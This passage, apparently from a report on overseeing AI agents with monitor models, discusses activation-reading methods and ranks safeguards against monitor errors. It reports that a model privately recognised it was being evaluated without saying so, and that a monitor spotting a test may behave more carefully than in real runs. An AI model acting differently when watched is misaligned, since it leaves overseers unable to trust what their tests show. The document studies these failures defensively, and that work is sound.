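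*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more promising tool, which turns a model's internal activity into sentences. One model describes a snapshot of the activity in words, and another tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt snapshot as close as possible to the original. They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

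That result is a reason for caution about planted events, because a monitor that recognises a test may report it more carefully than a real run. The method could also be useful on monitors themselves. If a monitor's activity showed that it had registered the missing eligibility check before it wrote that the agent had made one, the error would look like a prior override rather than an encoding failure, and the company could try a different prompt. If the activity showed no sign that the monitor had registered the gap, shorter transcripts or a rule check would be more likely to help.

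But a language model writes these descriptions too, and the training rewards successful rebuilding rather than faithful wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training anyway. Nobody seems to have checked whether the descriptions are biased towards what is typical.

Examining a model's internal activity is also better for finding a problem than for ruling one out. *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai* argues that, when looking for deception, a person who understood 99.9% of a model could still have missed the part that mattered. Similarly, finding no sign that the monitor noticed something doesn't prove that it failed to notice. Another obstacle is that this work requires specialists and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

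### What to adopt first

The changes below are ordered by judgement, starting with those that take little effort and have reasonable evidence behind them. If a company's own tests with planted events support a different order, it should use that order instead.

| Order | Safeguard | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral questions, description before verdict, "not in the transcript" as an answer | A new prompt | Good in people, mixed in models |
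| 2 | A source, step number and exact quotation for each claim | A small program and longer reports | Stops invented quotations, but its effect on schema-driven errors is untested |
| 3 | Rules for required steps, and lists of missing and rare ones | Engineering for each type of task | Strong for foreseen steps |
| 4 | Planted events with unedited twins | Careful editing and some of the reviewers' time | Directly measures the miss rate for the events planted |
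| 5 | Raw evidence beside the report, and random reading of full transcripts | Staff time every week | Fairly good for raw evidence; random reading is slow but can find the unforeseen |
| 6 | Commands first, the agent's account later | About twice the reading | Mixed |
| 7 | A separate second monitor | About twice the monitoring | Limited by shared errors |
| 8 | Monitors that read internal activity | Specialists and access to the model | Promising but early |

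A shop whose agents issue refunds should move the third row to the top, because it knows which steps must occur and missing one costs money. A laboratory whose agents do open-ended research can specify few required steps in advance, so it will have to rely more on planted events and human readers. Both would benefit from running a small set of planted events before changing anything, to get a baseline miss rate.
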